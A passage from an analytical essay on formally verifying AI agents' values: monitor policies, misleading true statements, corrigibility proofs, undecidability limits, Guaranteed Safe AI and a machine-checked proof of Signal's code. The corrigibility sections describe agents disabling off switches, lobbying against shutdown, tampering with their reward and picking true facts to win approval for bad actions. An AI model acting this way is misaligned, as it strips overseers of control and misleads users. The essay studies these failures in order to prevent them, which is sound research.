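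Systems differ in who looks for such problems. AWS leaves the review to its customers, who get a report on how well the rules match the source document. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes tools that automate some of the corrections. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a second language model to judge whether the generated rules reflect the original instructions. This costs less than hiring an expert, but the second model may misread the same sentence that the first one did. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that translation by a language model carries no formal guarantee, and recommends checking, among other things, that every relevant requirement has at least one rule.

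Human review can also fail. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to formal policies that control access to computer systems. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time, compared with 93% when a tool described in readable form which requests the policy allowed. So a company that has a person approve its formal policy should probably show that person a readable description of what the policy permits, not just the formulas.

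Reviewers also have to notice which rules the translation can't express. *interwhen* (2026), which turned τ²-bench's retail policy into checking programs, contrasts firm rules, such as where to send the refund for a cancelled order, with informal ones like "prioritize customer satisfaction", which are harder to check. A formal rule can always include a symbol for such a value, as in *PL-Guard* (2026), which translates policies into probabilistic rules with symbols such as "harmful response". But something still has to read the response and decide whether it is harmful. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* advises customers to avoid policies that make the translation step interpret a value.

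### "The customer confirmed" and "the agent did not mislead the customer"

Both requirements protect the customer's ability to make their own choice. The first is easy to enforce once there is a reliable confirmation screen, because LeanGuard only has to check for a record that matches the call. The second is harder to enforce because it depends on what the customer came to believe and why.

Checking every sentence for truth would not be enough. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, show that statements which follow logically from true premises can still mislead people. In a shop version of one of their patterns, the agent says, "If you pay by gift card, you won't be able to exchange this order again." This is true, because nobody can exchange an order twice, but most people would conclude that paying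 by credit card keeps the option open. A customer who chooses the credit card for that reason then sees an accurate confirmation screen and agrees. Every rule in the Lean policy holds, and a solver could derive the agent's sentence from the shop's policy.

Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model list the conclusions people would probably draw from a statement, and checking those conclusions too. This would catch the gift card sentence if the list included the right conclusion. They acknowledge that models may also generate irrelevant ones.

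Omissions and lies by the customer cause similar trouble. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service might approve the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

A company can still move part of the second requirement into the first. It could make the confirmation screen for every exchange state that no further exchange is possible, and have the monitor reject confirmations from any other screen. That would correct the false impression about gift cards for customers who read the screen. Like the care robot's use of assent to represent autonomy, this approach is limited because someone has to anticipate each way of misleading a customer. For the ways nobody anticipates, the company could have people review a random sample of conversations.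 This would give it an estimate much like an accuracy figure, as long as the reviewers agreed on what counts as misleading.

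## An agent that accepts shutdown: five ranked values

A monitor like LeanGuard protects people only if the agent can't bypass it. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, points out that this is often easy to ensure for a limited system. Engineers can give a self-driving car an off switch that nothing under the car's control can damage. Ensuring this is much harder for an advanced agent with an internet connection, which might find new ways to act on the world. Some researchers therefore try to design "corrigible" agents, which have no incentive to interfere with human control.

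Nate Soares and colleagues set out five conditions for corrigibility in 2015. A corrigible agent:

1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button
2. does not try to prevent anyone from pressing it
3. does not press it or cause anyone else to press it
4. builds other agents only if they accept shutdown too
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a proof that an agent with five ranked utilities meets these conditions. The specification is deliberately small, partly because other work by Nayebi suggests that alignment gets harder as the number of objectives grows.

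Even this short list is open to dispute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to shut it down.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017 to study when an agent would leave its off switch working. The agent can act immediately and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the agent off.

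Suppose the agent wants what the person wants, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 1 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and turning itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true, the agent waits for the person to decide, because the person allows the action only if it is good, which makes waiting worth 0.6 on average.

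If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 − e, and the agent bypasses the switch when e is above 40%. A more confident agent tolerates less human error. If it is 95% sure the action is good, it bypasses the switch when e is above 5%.

The result has other weaknesses. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), it depends on the agent already trying to maximise the person's utility, and getting an agent to do this is a difficult open problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

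Nayebi's agent doesn't need to be uncertain about what people want, because one of its utilities rewards waiting directly.

### The case against a single reward

Giving the agent a single reward instead, and adjusting it until the agent behaves well, is delicate. Holtman shows why with a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 for each one after that. An electric car earns 1 before or after the press. The agent can give up some production to lobby for an earlier or later press, and with these rewards it lobbies for a later one. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to 2 stops the lobbying, but raising it to 2.5 makes the agent lobby for an earlier press.

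Nayebi argues that no single reward can meet all five conditions across a whole class of environments. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Three assumptions define the class:

- An action called OFF shuts the agent down, after which it earns 0 forever.
- An action called REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
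- Some catastrophic states have positive rewards, although people consider them bad.

The proof compares the total reward from each choice. If the highest ordinary reward is 1, the constant is 2.1 and γ is 0.9, then OFF is worth 0, an agent that never tampers can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and REWIRE is worth 21. So the agent doesn't shut down if continuing earns anything, and it tampers with its reward whenever it can. Nayebi also constructs an environment in which the only route to a high reward passes through a catastrophe.

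Much depends on these assumptions. A designer could deal with the first problem by penalizing the agent for continuing after someone presses the button. REWIRE would erase that penalty too, but only an agent that values whatever reward it will receive has a reason to choose it. Holtman's agents judge the future by their current reward function, so they have an incentive to protect it. Holtman presents a proof that such agents can meet all five conditions with a modified reward function, as long as nothing in their environment is strong enough to break their safety features. The two results are compatible because they model tampering differently.

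Nayebi's solution also adds its five utilities into one number. Nayebi replies in the published version that this avoids the impossibility result because the weights make the safety utilities dominate the task reward. But the weighted sum is still a single reward, so the impossibility argument would apply to it if the game included REWIRE and the agent valued the constant it would receive. The proof succeeds partly because the one-step game has no such action.

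### Five utilities and their weights

These are the five utilities, with an example of weights that satisfy the theorem:

| Utility | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or turning itself off | α₁ = 34 |
| Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise as low as −1 | α₂ = 23 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every sentence the agent utters is true, otherwise −1 | α₃ = 22 |
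| Low impact | 0 if the agent causes no side effects, otherwise as low as −1 | α₄ = 21 |
| Task reward | Between −B and B | α₅ = 1 |

To measure side effects, designers list some other goals, such as keeping the power on. The penalty is the average change in how well the world satisfies those goals. Let |c_min| be the smallest penalty above zero. With ten yes-or-no goals, changing one of them for certain costs 0.1, so take |c_min| = 0.1 and B = 1. Besides requiring the weights to fall from α₁ to α₅, the theorem has three conditions:

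- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅. Here 34 > 22 + 10.5 + 1 = 33.5.
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅. Here 22 > 10.5 + 1 = 11.5.
- α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅. Here 21 > 20.

The proof takes any policy that commits a violation, replaces the violation with the compliant choice and shows that the total rises even in the worst case:

| Violation | Highest total with the violation | Lowest total without it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
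| Acting at once or turning itself off | −34 + 22 + 1 = −11 | 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10 | 1 |
| Lying | 34 − 22 + 1 = 13 | 34 + 22 − 21 − 1 = 34 | 21 |
| A side effect of 0.1 | 34 + 22 − 2.1 + 1 = 54.9 | 34 + 22 − 1 = 55 | 0.1 |

So the best policy always waits, and under the rules of the game, the agent is off as soon as the person says no. Waiting never disables the switch, so the switch-access utility appears in none of the three conditions and the one-step proof doesn't use it.

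The third condition is hard to meet when the expected penalty is small. If an action has a 1% chance of cutting the power, the expected penalty is only 0.001, and α₄ would have to be more than 2,000 times α₅. Nayebi suggests rounding small penalties up or ignoring those below a threshold. Rounding up makes the agent treat a negligible risk like a serious one, while a threshold permits small harms.

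*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a 2025 paper, argues for utilities that rank values lexicographically instead of weighting them, which would avoid the search for weights. But if the agent had to learn these utilities, the slightest error in the highest-ranked one could override all the others.

### How accurate the utilities must be

In practice, developers would have to train models to estimate these utilities, and the agent would plan imperfectly. Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent fails to wait, lies or causes a side effect:

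P(failure) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × utility error).

C is the sum of the reciprocals of the three margins, so here it is 1/1 + 1/21 + 1/0.1, or about 11. The failure probability is at most about 11 times the combined error in the brackets.

To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, a developer must keep the combined error to at most 0.0009. Even with perfect planning, the estimated total utility must be within 0.00023 of the true value, although the total can range from −101 to 57.

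Better weights help only a little. With |c_min| = 0.1, the third margin is always less than α₄/10, so C is more than 10/α₄. The five weights add up to more than 4α₄. If each estimated utility can be wrong by δ and the errors add up, the bound is more than 4 × 10 × 4 × δ = 160δ. No choice of weights can guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% unless δ is below about 0.00006. The real failure rate may be much lower than the bound, but the theorem wouldn't show that.

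The abstract describes the errors as mean squared errors, which are averages, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all possible histories of the game. A good average test score doesn't provide that limit. Suppose a learned deference utility is wrong by 1 in one history out of a million and exact otherwise. Its mean squared error is 0.000001, but the largest error in the total is 34 and the bound is about 1,500. The bound establishes nothing, since no probability exceeds 1.

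In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Nayebi proposed using signals that developers could already get from language models, such as the probability of a stop token for deference and checks of factual accuracy for truthfulness. Nayebi first described the result as the "first implementable framework" for corrigibility, but in November changed this to the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game. The published version adds that it is not a "turn-key solution" for current language models.

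### True sentences and good outcomes

Nayebi defines truthfulness for a finite propositional language, which is a fixed set of statements about the state of the world and the agent's observations. Each statement comes with a list of the situations in which it is true, which sentences in ordinary English don't have.

The agent also can't see the whole state of the world, which creates a problem for the proof. Suppose an agent wants permission to start a pump. A sensor that is right 99% of the time shows a valve as closed. The only relevant sentence in the agent's language is "the valve is closed", and the person gives permission only after hearing it. Starting the pump is worth 1 if the valve is closed and −1 if it is open, and not starting it is worth 0.

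With the example weights, a silent agent gets 22 for truthfulness because it says nothing false. An agent that speaks gets 0.98 × 22 = 21.56 for truthfulness and 0.98 for the task, or 22.54 in total. If the other utilities are the same in both cases, the best policy is to speak, even though 1% of the agent's messages are false. The proof replaces each false sentence with a true one, but this agent doesn't know which of its sentences are false. The theorem that an optimal agent sends only true messages therefore seems to need the further assumption that the agent can tell which sentences are true.

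True sentences can also mislead, as with the shop's warning about gift cards. Nayebi replies that the low-impact utility blocks misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. That would cover the gift card case only if the goals the designers listed to preserve included the customer's ability to exchange the order. Otherwise, the agent chooses the true message with the highest expected task reward. If that reward is badly specified, the agent may choose the facts most likely to win approval for a bad action.

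Corrigibility alone also doesn't make an agent beneficial. Nayebi proves this with a case in which the action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1. A person who approves everything gets −2 from a perfectly corrigible agent. An agent can also be beneficial without being corrigible, for example if it disables its off switch and does something useful. To guarantee a benefit of at least zero, Nayebi assumes that shutdown does no harm on average and that the person switches the agent off whenever that is the better choice. The second assumption is about people, so verifying the agent can't establish it.

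In a later paper, Holtman describes an agent that provably meets all five conditions but is still less corrigible than people would ideally like.

### Many steps

Real agents take many steps, and a violation now might increase later rewards. Nayebi's extension of the proof covers this by requiring each margin to be larger than 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the weights, with α₅ multiplied by B. In the example, S is 101 and the smallest margin is 0.1, so γ must be below 0.0005. A reward at the next step would then count for less than a two-thousandth of the same reward now. The best choice of weights raises this limit only to about 0.011, or to about 0.09 if |c_min| is 1. Nayebi's formula gives higher limits, about 0.048 and 1/3, but it doesn't account for raising α₄ also forcing up α₁, α₂ and α₃, which increases S. Agents that plan ahead need a γ much closer to 1 than any of these limits.

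For such agents, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to limit their size. But applying the same limit at every step can't meet the requirement when γ is 0.5 or more. If the totals at each step lie within a range of width r, a violation lowers the current total by at most r, while the bound on what later steps could make up is rγ/(1 − γ), which is at least r for these values of γ.

Other parts of the extension are also weak. It meets the condition about building other agents by assuming that they inherit the same utilities. It measures gradual loss of control on a scale from 0 to 1, but its upper bound on the chance of passing 0.5 over 100 steps is 99.9%. It guarantees net benefit only if the expected task reward is at its maximum at every step and the error is zero. The one-step result is therefore much more informative than the extension.

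### What no verifier can decide

Nayebi also considers whether a verifier could tell if an agent will ever violate corrigibility after an attacker overwrites its utilities. No verifier can do this for every modified agent, because of the halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. For any program P, an attacker could modify an agent so that it runs P and violates corrigibility if and only if P stops. A verifier that worked for all modified agents would therefore determine whether P stops.

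Rice's theorem generalises this to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies these ideas to a gatekeeper that decides which programs an AI assistant may run. In one example, a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has proved or disproved it.

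A gatekeeper can confirm every violation of a prohibition by running the program until the violation happens, but no method can confirm every safe program. The requirement that every customer eventually gets an answer is even harder to check, because no method can confirm every program that meets it or every program that breaks it.

These results describe the worst case. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper rather than from typical ones. He also showed that a gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program. An operator worried about modified agents could similarly refuse to run any agent whose code differs from an approved version.

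### A limited number of steps

A time limit makes such questions decidable, because a verifier can run the program until the limit. According to Pérez-Acle, any checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. State explosion is a problem here too, because the number of possible histories can double or more with every observation. A computer could check every history for a simple agent over a few steps, but not for a language model that reads thousands of words.

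*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that finiteness alone doesn't solve the problem. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. If the system's size is fixed in advance, exhaustive search still works in principle but may take far too long.

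Nayebi claims that a verifier can efficiently certify safety over a limited number of steps without revealing private data. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of a violation within those steps. But the proposed test simulates the agent repeatedly, adds noise for privacy and passes the agent as safe if the estimated probability of a violation is below 1/4. With enough runs, an agent that violates corrigibility 10% of the time would nearly always pass. A lender could use this kind of statistical test for rare events, but this one is much less demanding than the 3 million trials needed to bound a failure rate at one in a million.

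### Incompleteness

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves a different kind of limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, output and policy as one string x, and proves that every sound formal system has a threshold such that, when n exceeds it, the system can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n".

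To see why, suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A program could then search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the x in that statement. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, so for large n it is much shorter than n. So x has a description much shorter than n, which contradicts what the system proved.

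Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant decision above a certain complexity. This doesn't follow, because the difficulty is in proving that a decision is complex, not in proving that it complies. An application to the lender could include a million random digits, and a verifier could still confirm compliance by checking that the applicant's debt doesn't exceed their income. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision, which makes sense only if such proofs exist for complex decisions.

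*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publicised this result in June 2026.

### Agents built for proof

The halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. The proof about overindebted applicants took a few lines, and Sankar and colleagues could prove that LeanGuard follows its rules because they wrote it with that proof in mind. Engineers can choose only designs that a verifier can handle, even if that means rejecting some safe ones.

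Nayebi mentions restricting agents in this way but thinks people are unlikely to do it. The worry is reasonable for language models, which developers choose for their abilities and not because they are easy to verify. But it is a prediction about developers, and no theorem implies it.

The theorems also apply to performance. No method can determine for every program whether it always returns the correct answer, just as none can determine whether it ever does something forbidden. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that values are harder to verify than performance. In Pérez-Acle's comparison, the prohibition is easier to check, because a gatekeeper can at least confirm when a program breaks it.

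## Guaranteed Safe AI: what changes when proofs become cheap

Choosing a design that a verifier can handle solves only part of the problem. Someone also has to describe the world in which the system will act and define what counts as harm there. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing this for AI systems in general, including any that become more intelligent than people. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

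- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its environment
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that no violation can happen or an upper limit on the probability of one. It can apply to a single output, such as a plan, so the network that produced it may remain a black box. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can occur.

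Dalrymple and colleagues grade the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
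| 3 | Causal models that experts fully audit | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Test templates with random contents |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
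| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with known coverage after a limited time |
| 9 | | | Sound limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as strong enough. The proofs about collision avoidance networks would be at level 9. LeanGuard's rules would be a level 3 specification, and the care robot's rule about unresponsive people would be a level 4 specification, because a neural network decides whether someone has replied. A high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level for another.

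### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification under which an AI system never does anything that could plausibly cause harm to a person. This requires formal definitions of harm and causation. They cite theoretical proposals for both, but accept that neither is easy to formalise in general and that people disagree about some cases of harm.

A specification can compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise, but its writers then face a difficult choice between comparing overall death rates and comparing what happens to each patient. Suppose that 10 out of 100 patients would die without a treatment and 2 would die with it. The treatment might save 8 of the 10 and kill nobody, or it might save all 10 and kill 2 who would otherwise have lived. A specification that compares death rates permits the treatment in both cases, while one that forbids causing anyone's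 death permits it only in the first. A clinical trial can't show which case is real, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid needing a general definition of harm. Engineers can use a narrower measure suited to the context, such as a limit on how dangerous the molecules from an automated laboratory may be. But a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so when a capable system optimises against it. Engineers can also try to learn a specification from data about people's choices, though even unlimited data of this kind usually fit many different sets of preferences. Requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful would avoid defining harm, but would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

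The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues say "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". They mention societal risk curves, which set how many accidents of each size society will accept per year. These curves suit deaths, which are easy to count. For manipulation or unfair treatment, people would have to agree on what to count before they could set a limit.

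### Modelling people and measuring the world

One of the paper's examples is a household robot that must ensure no harm comes to humans. The description of its world model covers the layout of homes, the tasks and the limits on the robot's behaviour, but doesn't mention the people who live there. People caused most of the difficulties for the care robot in Barcelona.

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that makes one decision per second, an error rate of one in a million guarantees a probability of safety of at least about 92% over a day and 55% over a week.

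But ε has to describe the actions the system chooses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model wrongly predicts an excellent outcome for one action in a thousand, and a planner picks the best-looking of 10,000 actions. About ten of those predictions will be wrong in this way, and the planner may well pick one of them. An error rate measured on ordinary actions would then be far too low for the actions the planner picks.

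Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This is plausible, but a verifier needs a model that people can trust, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to cover them all. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but if the set leaves out deliberately ramming other cars, the guarantee doesn't apply when a driver does it. If ramming is included, no car can guarantee that it will avoid a collision, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found with the highway controller.

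Their broadest reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to write one, but the beliefs may still be false.

Proofs about the physical world also depend on measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to infer from data. They also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In response, they describe a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to build sensors and processors that provably reveal tampering. Such a sensor could prove that nobody had altered its reading, but someone could still distort the reading without tampering with the sensor, for example by holding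 a lighter under a thermometer.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has pursued these ideas since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed at first. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

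Part of the money was for training specialised AI systems, but ARIA dropped that work in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's other main task, building open-source tools for modelling and proof.

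Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who is now a technical adviser. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the programme cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

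Cybersecurity avoids the hardest parts of the original plan. The world model can be a description of a processor and an attacker, which is much easier to write than a description of a household. In 2025, however, ARIA also announced funding for six teams to study how specifications could reflect societal values. Ammann wants methods that let the people affected deliberate over acceptable risks, and mathematical bargaining solutions for combining their preferences.

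Defining harm remains difficult in the new thesis. One example specification Ammann mentions is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. That baseline wouldn't suit the care robot. If the robot ignores someone who has fallen, it meets the specification, because the outcome is the same as if it had done nothing.

Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. Six months later, a project outside the programme provided a practical example.

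### Proving Signal's encryption code

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system in which AI agents write proofs about software. Researchers had used it on libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same encryption protocol.

According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model then wrote the proofs in Lean, the language Sankar and colleagues used for LeanGuard. Finally, agents audited the work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review. The process took four weeks.

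The proofs concern the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs, so they don't have to assume that the compiler translated the source code correctly. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents first described the processor's instructions, memory and system calls in Lean. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines on the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million lines on whether the instructions implement the protocol.

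Nobody needs to read those 6.5 million lines, because Lean checks them. Dalrymple and colleagues write that, for proofs in general, people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. But Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the result also relies on about 26,000 lines that specify the security properties and describe the machine. Lean can't check whether these lines are right, because they define what the proofs are about. There are about 250 lines of proof for each of these lines.

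Libnanews reports that the proof assumes the low-level cryptographic components are correct, and it doesn't cover the whole app or every phone. Tom's Hardware notes that it probably wouldn't catch a malicious version of the app that copied people's messages.

The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the code they analysed. To check that the specifications could detect faults, they put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a proof that the altered code was insecure. This is useful evidence that the specifications were not too weak, since weaker ones might have accepted the faulty code, but two bugs are a small sample.

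### How much cheaper proofs have become

For comparison, Tom's Hardware gives twenty years for the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and six years for CompCert, a verified C compiler. These figures are best read as person-years (one person's work for a year), since the main seL4 paper appeared in 2009 and nobody was working on that kernel in 1989.

DeepMind's four weeks, on the other hand, are calendar time. A team of twenty working full-time for four weeks would have done about a year and a half of work. To calculate the real saving, we would need to know the team's size and computing costs. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Google hasn't disclosed what the project cost, and that the project had a head start from the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work. That earlier work was much narrower. Cryspen's *Helping Secure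 Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that covered only the core of one new component.

Other projects also suggest proofs have become much easier to produce. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports moving CompCert to Lean in six weeks with AI coding agents, although the agents had the original proof to work from. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or about 75 lines of proof for each line of code. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in Rust and verifying the new code. A presentation by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, quotes Son Ho of that project: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

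### Signal already had a definition of privacy

Cryptographers had spent years defining what Signal should guarantee. A simplified version of its design shows how precise such a definition can be. Suppose each message has its own key, and each phone calculates the next key from the current one:

k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), and so on,

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A thief who steals k₅ can calculate k₆, but not k₄, so earlier messages stay secret. To protect later messages too, the phones regularly agree on a fresh secret s and mix it in:

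k₆ = H(k₅, s).

A thief who has k₅ but not s is now locked out. The specification can therefore require that stealing a key reveals no earlier messages, and no messages after the next fresh secret. It must also list exceptions, such as a thief who still has access to the phone. The difficulty of reversing H is an assumption, like those about low-level components in DeepMind's proof.

DeepMind's researchers started from published definitions, but they still say that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". They also call writing specifications for real code a "stress test for the literature", which suggests that the published definitions needed more work before they fitted the program.

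Confidentiality is a human value, so Signal is an example of widely used software for which people have proved a value constraint. But the proof covers only part of privacy, since a friend can show someone's messages to other people without violating the specification.

### What cheap proofs could do for other values

The same tools could strengthen several earlier proofs. LeanGuard's guarantee assumes that every call with real consequences passes through the monitor. If the surrounding software is ordinary code, agents could try to prove that no such call can bypass the monitor. They could also prove that a care robot's compiled control software matches its verified design.

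Proofs that are easy to produce could also help people choose a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases in which two candidate specifications differ. For example, an agent could show the care robot's users how a one-minute limit on refusals differs from a rule that lets a fire override a refusal. It could then prove which version the robot's software meets. The users would still have to decide which they wanted.

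AlphaProof Code worked on a program that people had written. Neural networks are harder to verify, and many verifiers still fail on even small transformers. Dalrymple and colleagues mention replacing networks with ordinary software that AI writes or extracts from the networks. A lender could probably do this, since its program may need only a few quantities and a formula. Nobody knows how to do it for a customer-service agent that has to understand whatever a customer writes. Making proofs easier to produce also can't resolve the conflict between the three equalities in the COMPAS dispute.

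### When AI writes the specification

In DeepMind's project, AI models helped write both the specifications and the proofs. Xataka reports that Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, told Wired he doesn't want AI to generate both without human control. He compared letting it do so to taking an exam you wrote yourself.

The lender's rule about overindebted applicants shows what could go wrong. Suppose an AI agent writes this specification instead:

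Never approve an applicant whose debt exceeds their income and whose score is below 30.

The agent's specification places no limit on overindebted applicants who score 30 or more, the ones the lender is worried about, even though it looks like a stricter version of the rule. The proof is immediate, because the program never approves anyone who scores below 30. A planted bug would reveal the mistake. If someone removes debt from the formula, an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 60 and no late payments scores 40 and gets the loan. The faulty program violates the lender's rule but still meets the agent's specification.

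Formalisation can also reveal people's mistakes. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents a method for protecting AI agents' stored memory, reports that expressing its specification in Lean led to several corrections. Translation remains a weak point elsewhere, as An and colleagues found when a person corrected an airline's refund policy.

This evidence supports the claim that specification is now the bottleneck for some ordinary software. The evidence is limited, because DeepMind's statement is one team's account of its own work on a protocol that experts had already studied closely. Metz reports in The New York Times that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it for mathematics, partly because software is much messier. For neural networks, proof is still a bottleneck along with specification.

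AI may also make specifications easier to write. Human review is harder to speed up, since an expert has to understand each definition and compare it with what people want. When a specification covers human values, the reviewers would also have to include people the decisions affect.

Planted faults could help them, as they did with Signal. One could take a program that everyone considers fair, introduce a change that everyone considers unfair, and check whether the changed program violates the specification. But both of Signal's old bugs were uncontroversial, and engineers had already fixed them. Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about whether the original COMPAS program was faulty.

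## Combining several values in one specification

Any specification that contains more than one value needs a rule for combining them. Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about which measure of fairness mattered most, and the care robot's rules conflicted because nobody had decided whether a fire should take priority over a refusal. A verifier can check that an agent follows the combining rule, but the same decision can pass under one rule and fail under another.

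### Three actions and four rules

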